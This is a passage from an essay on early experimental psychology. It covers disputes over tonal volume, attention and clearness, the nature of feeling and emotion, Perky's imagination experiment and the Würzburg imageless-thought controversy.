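Titchener had another argument for treating volume and pitch as two attributes. He said that volume changes faster than pitch towards both ends of the scale and more slowly in the middle. Wundt had described simple tones as varying in only one dimension, so that from any given pitch one can go only up or down, and Titchener's observation is compatible with that. Even if the rates differ along the scale, knowing the pitch might still be enough to know the volume. Fahrenheit readings rise faster than Celsius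 readings, for example, but both measure the same temperature. To show that volume and pitch are separate attributes, one would have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

S. S. Stevens came closer to doing this in 1934, in experiments he reported in *The Attributes of Tones*. His listeners heard two tones of different frequency in alternation and adjusted the physical intensity of one until the two seemed equal in either volume, loudness or "density", meaning how compact or concentrated a tone sounds. Lower or more intense tones seemed to have more volume, so listeners had to strengthen the higher tone to match the two for volume. Density rose with both frequency and intensity, so they had to weaken the higher tone to match the two for density.

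These results are much better evidence than a row of tuning forks, because listeners would have chosen the same setting each time if "volume" and "density" had been two names for loudness. They also show that volume differs from pitch, since making a tone more intense increases its volume considerably but changes its pitch only slightly.

A pure, steady tone has only two adjustable physical properties, frequency and intensity, and four attributes (pitch, loudness, volume and density) depend on them. Once an experimenter has fixed the pitch and loudness, there is normally nothing left to adjust that could change the volume. The most an experimenter can do is hold the volume constant while the pitch and loudness change, as Stevens's listeners did when they matched two tones for volume. These matches do not show that volume passes the strict form of Titchener's test, so whether volume counts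 as a separate attribute depends on which test one uses.

Experiments narrowed this dispute by showing that listeners can make orderly judgments of volume, distinct from their judgments of pitch and loudness. But the experiments do not show whether volume belongs to the tone itself or is something listeners have learned to associate with it, since either would produce orderly judgments. They also do not show that a tone takes up space as a patch of colour does.

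### Is clearness a property of its own?

By 1908 Titchener had added clearness as an attribute, and he used it to explain attention. When a person listens to tones to decide whether they have volume, the tones are clear. If the same person is absorbed in other work while someone tries out tones in the next room, Titchener wrote, the sensations of tone are still there, but they are obscure. Clearness in this sense differs from loudness, because a person can attend closely to a faint sound and ignore a loud one. It also differs from sharpness of outline. Titchener and his students later replaced the word with "attensity" to avoid such confusions.

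According to Schwitzgebel's *Attensity* (2006), attensity is an attribute of visual experience only if two experiences can be alike in colour, shape, detail and everything else except how closely the person is attending. He describes two ways of denying that this can happen. Perhaps attention does not affect visual experience at all, only what the mind does with it afterwards, so a hat looks exactly the same whether or not one attends to it. Or perhaps attention changes how the hat looks, but only by changing something else, such as how vivid its colour is or how much detail one sees.

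It is hard to settle this by looking at a hat, because considering how the hat looks when one is not attending to it tends to draw attention to it. The test of inseparability has the same problem. If clearness is an attribute, a sensation with no clearness should not exist, but nobody can inspect a completely unattended sensation to see whether it is still there.

Titchener had already explained away a similar property, insistence. Some sensations, such as the smell of camphor, a bitter taste or certain pains, seem to force themselves on us. He treated this as a product of clearness together with quality, intensity or both, so it did not need to be listed separately. Someone who gives Schwitzgebel's second answer wants to do the same with clearness.

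Experiments on vision have since made that answer easier to test. In *Attention Alters Appearance*, Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) asked people to look at a central point while two small striped patches appeared briefly, one on each side. The patches could differ in contrast, the difference in brightness between their light and dark stripes. Just before the patches appeared, a dot flashed near where one of them would be, drawing attention there without any eye movement. Participants then reported which way the stripes tilted in whichever patch had the higher contrast, so the experimenters could infer which patch looked higher in contrast without asking directly.

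When the two patches had similar contrast, people tended to choose the one near the dot. They chose the two equally often only when the patch away from the dot had a somewhat higher physical contrast. Carrasco and her colleagues concluded that attention makes contrast look higher. If they are right, attention changes visual experience, which rules out Schwitzgebel's first answer. At least part of the change would be in an ordinary visual property, which fits his second answer.

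But a person who cannot tell which patch is stronger still has to choose one, and may favour the one near the dot. This would produce the same result without any change in how the patches look. Schneider and Komlos (2008), in *Attention Biases Decisions but Does Not Alter Appearance*, therefore asked people whether the two patches had the same contrast. Neither answer favours the patch near the dot, and the effect on apparent contrast disappeared. Anton-Erxleben, Abrams and Carrasco (2010) replied that judgments of equality are less sensitive and can have biases of their own. With a modified version of the task, they found that attention did raise apparent contrast.

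Another check is to ask people which patch has the lower contrast. If they simply favour the patch near the dot, they should choose it too often here as well. Carrasco's group found that they chose it less often, as expected if it looked higher in contrast. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but people could still be responding to something other than contrast. Beck and Schneider (2017), in *Attention and Mental Primer*, argue that attention makes a patch more salient, and that people asked to choose the patch with more contrast go by this salience. Salience in this sense is close to what Titchener meant by clearness.

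A direct test of Titchener's claim would make an attended and an unattended patch look the same in every property, other than clearness, that attention affects. If attention raises the apparent contrast of a patch, for example, the experimenter could lower its physical contrast until the two patches look equally strong. Titchener would expect the attended patch still to be clearer, while someone who thinks clearness consists only of such properties would expect no difference to remain. The studies of contrast do not test this, because they compare the patches in only one respect.

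This dispute is also partly about facts, and experiments have narrowed it, though less securely than for tones. There is reasonable evidence that attention changes apparent contrast. There is much less evidence about whether attention also adds something that belongs to no other attribute, and it is hard to see how to ask people about that without first explaining what "clearness" means.

### From elements to dimensions

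From about 1918 Titchener dropped the doctrine of elements from his lectures but kept the attributes. He began to teach his students to describe experience by five dimensions: quality, intensity, extensity (spread in space), protensity (duration) and attensity. He died in 1927 without publishing the new system in full.

Külpe's remark that a sensation has no core underneath its attributes helps to explain the change. If a complete list of attributes already describes the sensation, saying that an element has those attributes adds nothing to the description. Under the new approach, a psychologist can describe an experience as red, fairly bright, brief and in the centre of attention without deciding how many sensations it contains. An itchy sting, for example, can be described as both itchy and stinging, and nobody has to decide whether it is one sensation with two qualities or two sensations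 blended together.

Edwin Boring, a former student of Titchener's, made the change in print in *The Physical Dimensions of Consciousness* (1933). He thought psychologists should look for the process in the nervous system that corresponds to each dimension, and he hoped eventually to describe the dimensions of experience in physical terms. This approach gives psychologists evidence besides introspection. If the brain registered the intensity and quality of light by separate processes, psychologists would have a reason to treat them as two dimensions even though observers cannot vary them separately. Müller had reasoned similarly about grey.

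But psychologists still have to decide which dimensions belong on the list. Calling them dimensions instead of attributes doesn't make it any clearer whether black and white are the ends of a scale of quality or of intensity. A physiologist looking for the process that corresponds to intensity needs to know which changes in experience count as changes of intensity. Boring's main dimensions were quality, intensity, extensity and protensity. He left out attensity, which Titchener had used to explain attention.

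## Is a feeling a kind of sensation or something else?

Boring's main dimensions also left out pleasantness. Someone in a hot bath feels warmth and enjoys it, and psychologists disagreed about what the enjoyment is. It could be a property of the warmth, a further sensation that comes with it, an element of a different kind, or an attitude towards the warmth. Even if the water stays just as hot, the bather may find it unpleasant half an hour later.

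The vocabulary made the dispute harder to follow. Wundt complained in *Chief Forms and General Attributes of Psychical Elements*, a chapter of his *Outlines of Psychology*, that older writers had sometimes swapped the words "sensation" and "feeling", and that physiologists still called touch the "sense of feeling". Psychologists in this dispute mostly used "feeling" for something as simple as the enjoyment of a bath and "emotion" for something larger, such as anger, so a correct theory of emotion might not explain feeling.

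### Property, element, sensation or attitude

In the 1893 edition of his main textbook, Wundt treated pleasantness as a third attribute of sensation, alongside quality and intensity. Külpe objected that same year that pleasantness has its own intensity and duration, which an attribute should not have. He added that a sensation disappears if it loses an attribute altogether, whereas a sensation that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant can remain perfectly distinct. Titchener thought these arguments unanswerable. But a sensation can also lose its saturation without disappearing, and Titchener still counted saturation as an attribute, so he could not consistently rule out pleasantness on this second ground alone.

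By 1896 Wundt had made feelings a separate class of element. He argued that sensations relate to objects, while feelings depend on the person's attitude, so the same sensation can bring different feelings on different occasions. He also thought that sensations range between extremes that are very different but not opposite, such as the lowest and highest audible tones, while feelings range between opposites, such as pleasantness and unpleasantness, with a neutral point between them. He gave the example of a sweet taste that changes from agreeable to disagreeable as it grows steadily stronger.

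Critics replied that some sensations come in opposites too, such as warmth and cold, or hunger and fullness. Titchener answered that warmth and cold belong to two different senses, and that only the thermometer puts them on one scale. He had once searched experimentally for the neutral point where one turns into the other and never found it, and Külpe, who believed the point existed, admitted that he had not found it either. Titchener suspected that we call such pairs opposites because we usually like one and dislike the other. He may be right, but this explanation makes Wundt's criterion hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any opposition among sensations to feelings instead.

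Carl Stumpf, a philosopher and psychologist in Berlin, argued in 1906 that simple feelings are sensations. He counted bodily pain, well-being, the pleasure in a tickle, sexual feelings, and the agreeableness of colours, tones and tastes among these feelings. The philosopher Denis Fisette explains that Stumpf classed them with colours and sounds as sensory qualities and distinguished them from emotions, which concern a situation the person has judged to be real. Fear of losing a job, for example, depends on believing that the job is at risk, whereas a toothache does not depend on a belief.

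Stumpf put the burden of proof on those who held that feeling was an extra kind of element. His best case was pain, because researchers had recently shown that the skin has spots specifically sensitive to it. Titchener accepted that there is a sense of pain but distinguished the sensation from its unpleasantness. Stumpf made a similar distinction for colours and tones, but he thought their agreeableness was a second sensation accompanying the first.

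A later experiment supports the distinction for pain. In *Pain Affect Encoded in Human Anterior Cingulate But Not Somatosensory Cortex* (Rainville, Duncan and colleagues, 1997), hypnotised volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water. The experimenters suggested that the pain would be either more unpleasant or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed accordingly, while their ratings of the pain's intensity changed little. Hypnosis may have affected the ratings more than the experience, but the result counts against the view that unpleasantness is simply part of the pain sensation. Unpleasantness could still be a second sensation that accompanies the pain.

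Stumpf's former teacher Franz Brentano thought that even sensory pleasure is an attitude. On this view, someone who enjoys the warmth of a bath has a favourable attitude towards feeling it, much as loving someone is an attitude towards that person. This easily explains how the bather can stop enjoying the same warmth. It is less clear what having this attitude is like. If it has its own feel, one can ask again whether that feel is a sensation.

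William James and the Danish physician Carl Lange independently held that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. According to James, seeing a bear directly causes a person to tremble, and the fear is the experience of the trembling, the racing heart and the other bodily changes. On the ordinary view, the fear comes first and causes the trembling. James asked readers to imagine a strong emotion and then subtract every bodily symptom, and he predicted that only a cold judgment would remain. This theory makes fear largely a matter of bodily sensations, but it leaves open whether their unpleasantness is itself a sensation.

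The physiologist Walter Cannon argued against James's theory in 1927. He pointed out that the internal organs react in much the same way in different emotions, and that animals still behave emotionally after surgery has cut most of the nerve connections between those organs and the brain. A defender of James could reply that an animal's behavior does not show what it feels. Cannon's point about the organs is harder to answer, because the theory requires bodily differences wherever emotions differ.

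### Can anyone attend to a feeling?

In his 1908 lectures, Titchener examined six proposed ways of telling feelings from sensations and found only two promising. Some failed because psychologists gave conflicting reports. Külpe, for example, thought that the pleasure of imagining something is usually as strong as the pleasure of perceiving it, while the American psychologist George Trumbull Ladd thought it much weaker. Others failed because sensations behave in the same way as feelings. For example, people get used to smells as well as to pleasures.

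One of the two remaining criteria was Wundt's distinction between differences and opposites. The other, which Titchener considered the most important, was that feelings lack clearness. Attending to a tone makes it clearer, but when a person attends to the tone's pleasantness, he claimed, the pleasantness disappears and some sensation takes its place. Külpe had received similar reports from an observer who often insisted that the feeling had vanished under attention.

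The psychologists Zoneff and Meumann tested this by asking observers to attend sometimes to a stimulus and sometimes to the feeling it aroused. Some observers took the second instruction to mean giving themselves up to the feeling, and it grew stronger. Others tried to analyse it, for example by considering how pleasant it was, and it weakened or disappeared. Titchener tentatively suggested that the observers whose feelings grew stronger had been attending passively to the underlying sensation, and that the others had tried to attend to the feeling and failed. Meumann drew the opposite conclusion. He later wrote that anyone could confirm at any time that feelings can be analysed like other states of consciousness.

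Both men could keep their positions because "attend" had two meanings in the experiment. If it includes giving oneself up to a feeling, people can attend to feelings. If it means only analysis, the results favour Titchener, although a feeling that fades under analysis must have been open to it for at least a moment. Every introspective theory of feeling also still faces the difficulty that Titchener had noticed in observing anger.

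### How many dimensions do feelings have?

Wundt distinguished three directions in which feelings vary, from pleasant to unpleasant, from exciting to subduing, and from tense to relaxed. Red is exciting and blue subduing, for example, and a person waiting for a sound feels a strain that relaxes when the sound comes. One feeling may belong to all three directions or to only one. Each direction includes countless different feelings, so the unpleasantness of a toothache differs in quality from that of a tragedy.

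Titchener accepted only pleasantness and unpleasantness, each with a single quality. He attributed excitement and tension to sensations from the muscles and internal organs. On his account, the toothache and the tragedy are unpleasant in the same way, but different sensations and ideas come with them. Angell (1906), who taught Watson at Chicago, also did not accept Wundt's additions. He separated feeling from knowing with the example of someone looking at a picture, who answers "a picture" when asked what she is thinking of and "agreeably" when asked how it affects her. Josiah Royce thought two dimensions were enough, pleasantness and restlessness, while Oskar Vogt distinguished four.

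Titchener tested Wundt's account on one of Wundt's own examples, the chord of C, E and G. According to Wundt, each note has a feeling in two dimensions, which makes six parts. The three possible pairs of notes add one feeling each, and the whole chord adds another, so the complete feeling has ten parts, though some may fade into the background. Titchener had listened to the chord repeatedly and found it slightly pleasant. He invited his audience of psychologists to try it. He accepted that Wundt could reply that the parts had fused, and that they might have. But he argued that even if the feelings of the single notes had merged completely, the chord should have had a richness that he could not find.

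Wundt's main evidence was also his own introspection, and his reports varied. In 1900 he wrote that pure spectral red and blue had nothing to do with pleasantness, and that he could not say which he preferred. Two years later he described both as highly pleasing. Titchener did not think this refuted Wundt's theory, because Wundt had always said that a feeling depends on a person's whole state of mind.

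### Pulse and breathing

Wundt and his supporters also looked for evidence in the body. Their observers sat still while the experimenter presented a stimulus, such as a colour, a taste or a series of beats, and instruments recorded their pulse and breathing. Afterwards the observers said what they had felt. Wundt reported a different pulse pattern for each kind of feeling. The pulse became slower and stronger in pleasure, and faster and weaker in displeasure. Tension made it slower and weaker, and relaxation made it faster and stronger. Excitement strengthened it and calm weakened it, without changing its speed.

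Titchener was willing to grant all these results for the sake of argument, but he objected that a pulse record cannot show whether a feeling is an element. Anger may also have its own effect on the heart, yet Wundt regarded anger as a compound of simpler feelings, and he had warned that an experience can be distinctive without being elementary. Even if tension consists of sensations from tightened muscles, as Titchener believed, it should still affect the pulse.

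Someone who agreed with James could also accept the records and say that the observers were feeling the changes the instruments recorded. Better instruments could not remove a further difficulty. To match a pulse pattern with a feeling, the experimenters first had to know which feeling the observer was having, and they learned this from reports that already used Wundt's categories.

### Comparing colours, tones and beats

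Titchener thought he could test the theory by asking observers for simple preferences. He published one set of experiments himself, and his student Hayes (1906) published another in *A Study of the Affective Qualities*. They used the kinds of stimulus Wundt had recommended, with colours and musical tones for excitement and metronome beats at different speeds for tension.

The observer was given two stimuli at a time and decided which was more pleasant. Every stimulus was paired with every other, so ten tones would require 45 comparisons. In other rounds the observer went through the same pairs and chose the stimulus that was more unpleasant, exciting, depressing, tense or relaxing. The observer only had to let the two stimuli take effect and say which made the stronger impression, without analysing anything.

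The experimenters then ranked the stimuli by how often the observers had chosen them. If pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, a tone near the top of one ranking should be near the bottom of the other. If excitement is a separate dimension, its ranking should differ from both. Titchener also expected judgments of a true feeling to be immediate. If observers had to think of an association or notice their muscles before answering, that would suggest excitement and tension were not feelings in their own right.

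Observers easily judged pleasantness and unpleasantness, and the two rankings were opposites. They also found tension easy to judge, but they described it as a bodily sensation, and the more tense a series of beats seemed, the more unpleasant they found it. The stimuli they judged exciting were the pleasant ones when they took "exciting" as the opposite of "depressing", but the unpleasant ones when they took it as the opposite of "calming". Observers without special instructions switched between the two meanings, and their rankings changed accordingly. Titchener concluded that there was no evidence for Wundt's additional dimensions.

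He also explained how a supporter of Wundt could reject the result. The experiments were few, and they all came from one laboratory that had already criticised the theory, and he could not prove that two separate dimensions would never produce the same ranking. Ranking a group of people by height, for example, may give much the same order as ranking them by weight, even though height and weight are different. Separating the two requires some people who are short and heavy and others who are tall and light. Tones and metronome beats are mild stimuli of a few similar kinds. A fairer test would have included excitement that people enjoy, such as winning a race, and excitement they dislike, such as narrowly avoiding a car crash.

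The finding about the word "exciting" is harder to dismiss. Wundt had put calm and depression at the same end of one scale, although most people like being calm and dislike being depressed. The observers' answers depended on which of the two they had in mind, so two laboratories could both ask how exciting a colour is and in effect be asking different questions. This does not refute Wundt, since a depressed person and a calm one might be equally unexcited but differ in pleasantness.

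Titchener doubted that the opposing psychologists felt differently. He thought they approached the same experiences with different systems in mind, and he quoted Ebbinghaus's remark that Wundt and his opponent in this dispute, the philosopher Friedrich Jodl, were not talking about the same things. He still denied that the dispute was only about labels, because how a psychologist classifies feeling affects the rest of their theory. That is true, but theories can differ in this way without predicting different experiences.

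### Bright and dull pressure

Evidence against Titchener's view came from his own laboratory at Cornell. In *An Experimental Study of the Affective Qualities*, John Paul Nafe (1924) asked trained observers to describe the pleasantness or unpleasantness that various stimuli aroused. They described pleasantness as a bright, lively kind of pressure and unpleasantness as a dull, heavy one, both vaguely located in the body. Pressure is a sensation, so if the reports were accurate, feelings were sensations too, and Titchener had been wrong in 1908 to treat them as a separate class.

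But Titchener's 1908 account suggests a different explanation. If a feeling slips away when someone attends to it and leaves a bodily sensation in its place, Nafe's observers would have reported bodily sensations whether or not feelings are sensations. The words "bright" and "dull" are also doubtful evidence. People call a mood bright because it is pleasant, so an observer who reports a bright pressure may be describing an ordinary pressure that she likes.

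Paul Thomas Young, another of Titchener's former students, tried to confirm Nafe's finding at the University of Illinois in 1927, but his observers did not describe feelings as pressures. This led to the kind of stalemate Watson had complained about, since Nafe's defenders could blame the training of Young's observers, and critics could say that Cornell had taught its observers to look for sensations.

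An experimenter would have to find feeling and pressure occurring separately to show that they are different. If people sometimes had the same bright pressure without enjoying anything, the two could not be identical. If they always occurred together, they might be the same thing, or one might cause the other.

### Emotion researchers since 1981

Later psychologists mostly argued about emotions and relied less on trained introspection, but they did not agree on definitions either. According to Gendron and Barrett (2009), the conventional history describes two traditions. The "basic emotion" tradition treats emotions such as fear and anger as distinct biological kinds, and the "appraisal" tradition explains them by how people evaluate their situation. Gendron and Barrett add a third, which holds that the mind constructs emotions from more general ingredients.

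In *A Categorized List of Emotion Definitions, with Suggestions for a Consensual Definition*, Kleinginna and Kleinginna (1981) collected 92 definitions of emotion and nine statements by writers who doubted that the concept was useful. They sorted these into eleven categories by what each emphasised, such as feelings, bodily processes or expressive behaviour. They then proposed their own definition, in which emotion is a complex set of interactions that can produce feelings, thoughts, bodily changes and behaviour. Nearly everyone could accept this definition, partly because the word "can" makes none of these effects necessary. Researchers could not use it to decide whether someone whose heart races, but who feels nothing, is having an emotion.

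Carroll Izard (2010) surveyed about 35 leading researchers on the meaning of "emotion" and reported their answers in *The Many Meanings/Aspects of Emotion*. They broadly agreed that emotions involve brain circuits, bodily and behavioural responses, and a feeling that motivates thought and action. They also largely agreed about what emotions do and how people regulate them. But they did not agree on one definition, and Izard concluded that "emotion" could not be defined as a single concept. He advised researchers to say what they meant by the word each time they used it.

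Paul Ekman (2016) found more agreement in *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About*. He wrote to 248 researchers, and 149 replied. Of these, 88 per cent thought there was compelling evidence that some aspect of emotion is universal, and 80 per cent thought there was such evidence for universal signals in the face or voice. Most accepted anger (91 per cent), fear (90), disgust (86), sadness (80) and happiness (76) as established emotions. Only about half thought there was compelling evidence that each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes, a claim close to what James's theory requires.

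These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Two in five of the people Ekman contacted did not reply, and he was the best-known defender of basic emotions. The answers also don't show that the respondents meant the same thing. One researcher may say that fear is established because people everywhere report the same feeling, and another because animals share a brain circuit for responding to threats. Both would count towards the 90 per cent but could still disagree about whether a rat that freezes is afraid.

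A larger project, the Human Affectome, began with language. In *WordNet-feelings* (2018), Siddharthan, Cherbuin, Eslinger and colleagues examined 11,386 dictionary senses of English words and classified 3,664 as feelings, in nine categories. That total depends on the working definition of "feeling" they wrote beforehand, much as the number of colour sensations depended on the counting rule. In the project's main theoretical paper, *The Human Affectome* (2024), Schiller, Yu, Alia-Klein and colleagues wrote that theories of affect had multiplied instead of converging because researchers began from different assumptions. They proposed starting from the purpose of affect, which they took to be keeping a person within a comfortable range and monitoring how well that is going. This may help to organise the field, but researchers who agree about what a feeling is for can still disagree about whether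 it is a sensation.

### Scoring a contented person

A researcher who wants to know how good people feel can ask them to rate their state from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). Another common choice is the PANAS, a questionnaire from David Watson, Clark and Tellegen's *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (1988). People rate how far each of its twenty words applies to them, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). Ten of the words measure "positive affect", and their ratings add up to a score between 10 and 50.

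A woman is reading in her garden, calm and thoroughly content. A cyclist is on the starting line of a race, eager but uncomfortably nervous. They might answer as follows.

| Item | Reader | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Interested | 3 | 5 |
| Excited | 1 | 5 |
| Strong | 2 | 4 |
| Enthusiastic | 1 | 4 |
| Proud | 2 | 3 |
| Alert | 2 | 5 |
| Inspired | 2 | 3 |
| Determined | 1 | 5 |
| Attentive | 3 | 5 |
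| Active | 1 | 4 |
| **Positive affect (10–50)** | **18** | **43** |
| **Pleasantness (1–9)** | **8** | **6** |

The reader scores higher on the pleasantness scale, but the cyclist scores much higher on positive affect. The results differ because the ten positive-affect words mostly describe energy and engagement. None of them is "calm", "content" or "happy", so the reader has almost nowhere to record how good she feels. Her low score on the other half of the PANAS, which has words such as "upset" and "nervous", would show that she is not distressed, but someone who felt nothing in particular could score just as low.

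The PANAS paper defines positive affect as enthusiasm, activity and alertness. Watson and Tellegen later preferred the name "positive activation", and a longer version of the questionnaire measures serenity separately. The score is therefore accurate by that definition, but it is natural to misread "positive affect" as "feeling good". Suppose the cyclist gives up racing, takes up gardening and comes to feel as the reader does. His pleasantness rating would rise from 6 to 8, but a study that used only the PANAS would record that his positive affect had fallen by more than half.

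## What is a mental image, and can there be thought without one?

If the woman reading in her garden closes her eyes and pictures the roses, she has a mental image of them. Psychologists disagreed about how closely images resemble sensations. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made famous the view that an image is a fainter copy of a sensation. If so, it should be possible to confuse an image with a weak enough sensation. Others thought that images also differ from sensations in character. Psychologists also disagreed about whether thinking needs images at all. If sensations, images and feelings are the only mental elements, a person who thinks about justice must be having some of them. From 1901, psychologists at Würzburg in Germany reported thoughts that seemed to contain none of them.

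### Perky's hidden projector

In 1910 Cheves West Perky, a student of Titchener's at Cornell, published an experiment in which people mistook a real picture for something they were imagining. Burnett (2024) reconstructs the procedure in *The Eye and the Mind*. The observer sat about 25 feet from a framed sheet of frosted glass that looked like part of the wall and stared at a white dot in the middle. An experimenter sitting nearby asked the observer to imagine a tomato. In a hidden room behind the glass, two more experimenters had a tomato-shaped stencil and a red filter ready in front of a lamp. Once the observer began to describe an image, they slowly raised the light from too faint to see to a level people can normally see. Gauze softened the edges of the shape, and one experimenter swung the stencil slightly to make it waver. The experimenters repeated the procedure with a book, a banana,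 an orange, a leaf and a lemon.

Perky tested three children, then nearly thirty undergraduates, then graduate students trained in introspection. Apart from a few occasions when a noise or a glint of light revealed the projection, they all believed that they were imagining what they saw. One tried to imagine a maple leaf and was surprised to get an elm leaf. Others had pictured a banana lying on its side and found that it had turned upright, like the one projected on the glass. Observers also described details that had not been projected, such as the veins of the leaf. Perky concluded that people can mistake a clearly visible picture for a mental image.

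The upright bananas show that the light affected what people imagined, but not that people consciously saw it. People in the room who were not trying to imagine anything noticed the colours easily, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*. When the psychologist Sydney Segal first tried to repeat the experiment in the 1960s, her participants noticed the projections too, and she obtained Perky's result only after getting them to relax. She then projected pictures that differed from what she had asked people to imagine. When she projected a faint tomato, several people who were imagining the New York skyline described New York at sunset.

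Segal's explanation was that forming a visual image makes people less sensitive to light, so a picture that is visible to a bystander may be invisible to the person imagining. She and Fusella found support for this in 1970. Imagining a picture impaired people's detection of faint lights more than imagining a sound did, and the reverse was true for faint sounds. Psychologists now often call this loss of sensitivity the "Perky effect." Burnett thinks it explains only part of what Perky found. But if Segal was right, the observers had only one experience, an image, which they described correctly, and they were wrong only about what had shaped it.

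Hopkins (2012), in *What Perky Did Not Show*, argues that the result would be unsurprising even if the observers did consciously see the light. They saw a crude picture of a banana, and a person looking at a picture is aware of the thing it depicts without taking that thing to be really there. Visualising a banana is similar in this respect, so Perky's observers confused two experiences that had a lot in common. This explains why they did not think there was a banana on the wall, but it explains less well why they overlooked the patch of yellow light. Hopkins has to allow that they may have consciously seen the patch without realising it. One could test his account by asking people to imagine a plain yellow glow while projecting one. If they still took the light for a mental image, the mistake would not depend on seeing a picture.

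More recent experiments have looked at the opposite mistake, taking an imagined pattern for a real one. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective Signal Strength Distinguishes Reality from Imagination*, asked people to imagine a striped pattern while looking at a flickering screen on which a faint real pattern sometimes appeared. People were more likely to say a real pattern was there if they were imagining the same one, and if their image was vivid. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain combines imagined and real signals and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. In a 2025 brain-scanning study, Dijkstra and colleagues found that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in vision, predicted whether people judged a pattern real, even when they were wrong.

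This is evidence for Hume's view, at least as an account of how people tell images from sensations. It also fits Perky's result, since a faint projection might leave the combined signal too weak to seem real. But the patterns were faint and the screen was noisy, so strength may have been the only cue people had. In daylight, people can also check whether a rose stays in place when they look away and back, which an imagined rose may not do.

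### Thoughts at Würzburg

In a 1901 study, Karl Marbe looked for the experience that turns a perception into a judgment. In one experiment, the observer lifted two objects that looked the same, turned over the one that felt heavier, and described everything that had gone through their mind since lifting the second. Marbe found no experience that was always present, though his observers did report doubt, certainty, and realisations such as that a division would leave no remainder. In a related study, the psychologist Orth heard the word "mustard" and answered "grain". In between, he noticed something he could describe only as the suggestion of a familiar phrase. The Würzburg psychologists called such states "conscious attitudes".

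Narziss Ach proposed an explanation for the "awareness" that his observers reported. A person who is reading quickly understands the word "bell" without picturing a bell or imagining its sound. Ach thought that the word partly arouses memories of bells, too weakly for them to become conscious but strongly enough to make the reader aware of what the word means.

Karl Bühler gave his observers harder material, such as aphorisms by Nietzsche and philosophical questions they could answer with yes or no. One of his two main observers was Külpe, the head of the laboratory. When Bühler asked whether thought can grasp the nature of thought, Külpe took six seconds to say yes. He reported that the question first struck him as comical and that he suspected a trick. Then he thought of an objection Hegel had made to Kant. He knew exactly what the objection was, but the thought contained no words or pictures,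 and the name "Hegel" came only afterwards.

Külpe's report is hard to dismiss as a beginner's mistake, but he was not an independent witness, because he headed the laboratory and the report supported its main discovery. Nobody could repeat the trial under the same conditions either, because the question would not have surprised him twice. Wundt called this kind of study a counterfeit experiment. Robert Woodworth, in New York, nevertheless obtained similar reports with simpler questions. One of his observers, asked what costs more than gold, answered "diamonds" and then said that the thought of diamonds had come before the word and without any picture.

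In lectures published in 1909, Titchener replied that he and his observers at Cornell could find faint images or bodily sensations in such thoughts. He pictured a cow as a longish rectangle with a sort of pout, and meaning as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something soft. A scoop does not resemble meaning, so he had to explain how the image could stand for it. He held that an image or sensation gets its meaning from the other images and sensations around it. He added that once a word is thoroughly familiar, this context can drop out of consciousness and leave the nervous system to carry the meaning alone.

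That concession brought Titchener close to Ach. Both accepted that a practised reader can understand "bell" without any image of a bell, and both explained this by unconscious brain processes. But Ach thought the reader also has an experience of understanding, in addition to seeing the word, while Titchener saw no need to assume such an experience.

### Did the observers really disagree?

*Imageless Thought* (2006), a blog post about the controversy, retells the usual account, in which the two camps got different results from people introspecting under the same conditions. In this account, more introspection couldn't settle the matter, and psychologists largely abandoned the method. *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* (Monson and Hurlburt, 1993) argues that this account is wrong because the observers' reports largely agreed, and the theorists disagreed about how to interpret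 them.

Angell and the British philosopher G. F. Stout used the same description of experience as evidence for opposite views on thought without images. Stout had written that there was nothing absurd about such thought. Angell disagreed, and to show how much imagery his own thinking contained, he described a tingling sense of meaning that spreads out from a sentence as he reads it. Stout answered that this was exactly what he meant by imageless thought. Titchener thought it was also what the Würzburg psychologists meant by a conscious attitude.

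In *Imageless Thought* (1911), Angell explains that Stout had claimed only that understanding a word involves more than hearing or picturing it, not that people have thoughts with no image or sensation present. Angell knew of no serious psychologist who denied Stout's claim. Some of the remaining disagreement was about the word "image". Betts, for example, had left verbal images out of his study before reporting thoughts without images, so he could count a thought that someone had silently put into words as imageless.

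But Woodworth made the stronger claim that some moments of thought involve no relevant image or sensation at all, and Angell could not find any such moments in himself. This looks like a real difference between their reports, and Monson and Hurlburt's argument does not remove it. Angell complained that Woodworth mostly said what these thoughts were not like. He considered whether he and Woodworth had different kinds of mind, but found this as implausible as a race of people with six fingers on each hand. He preferred to believe that Woodworth and Bühler had overlooked something, perhaps silent speech, slight muscle tension, or an image so sketchy that it barely registered. He admitted that the number of trained people who reported imageless thoughts was suspiciously large for this explanation.

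It is also hard to say whether the reports from Cornell and Würzburg agree. Suppose a Cornell observer reads "bell", understands it, and reports a slight tightness in the throat. Monson and Hurlburt could say that this observer had the same thought Külpe might have had, along with a tight throat. Titchener could say that the understanding consisted of the tightness. Cornell had also trained its observers to describe sensations and leave out what a word meant, so their reports would tend to mention the throat and not the understanding. Readers who did not know which laboratory each report came from could sort the reports more fairly, but they could not recover what the observers had been trained to leave out.

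Woodworth accepted that sensations sometimes accompany a thought but considered them irrelevant to it. One could look for cases in which a person has the same thought with a picture one day, a word the next and a tight throat the day after. Such cases would show that no particular image is necessary, but they would not refute Titchener, who could reply that different images can carry the same meaning, just as a sentence means the same in different handwriting.

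Hurlburt's *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (1990) describes giving people a device that beeps during their ordinary lives. They note what they were experiencing at that moment and describe it later in an interview, sometimes taking half an hour over a single second. He does not ask them to explain the experience or say whether it is typical. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) report that people studied in this way often describe "unsymbolized thinking", a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. In one of their examples, a woman was wondering whether a friend would collect her in his car or his pickup truck, but she had no words for this in mind and pictured neither vehicle.

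These reports support Woodworth, because they come from ordinary people with no stake in a theory of mental elements. But the interviewers already had a name for what they heard, and a different method can give very different results. Hurlburt (2018) discusses two studies of whether people silently speak the words as they read. Readers reported doing so about 59 per cent of the time in Moore and Schwitzgebel's study, but only about 3 per cent in a study by Hurlburt and his colleagues. People may have meant different things by inner speech in the two studies. If not, it is hard to see how both figures could be accurate.

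### How many people have no images?

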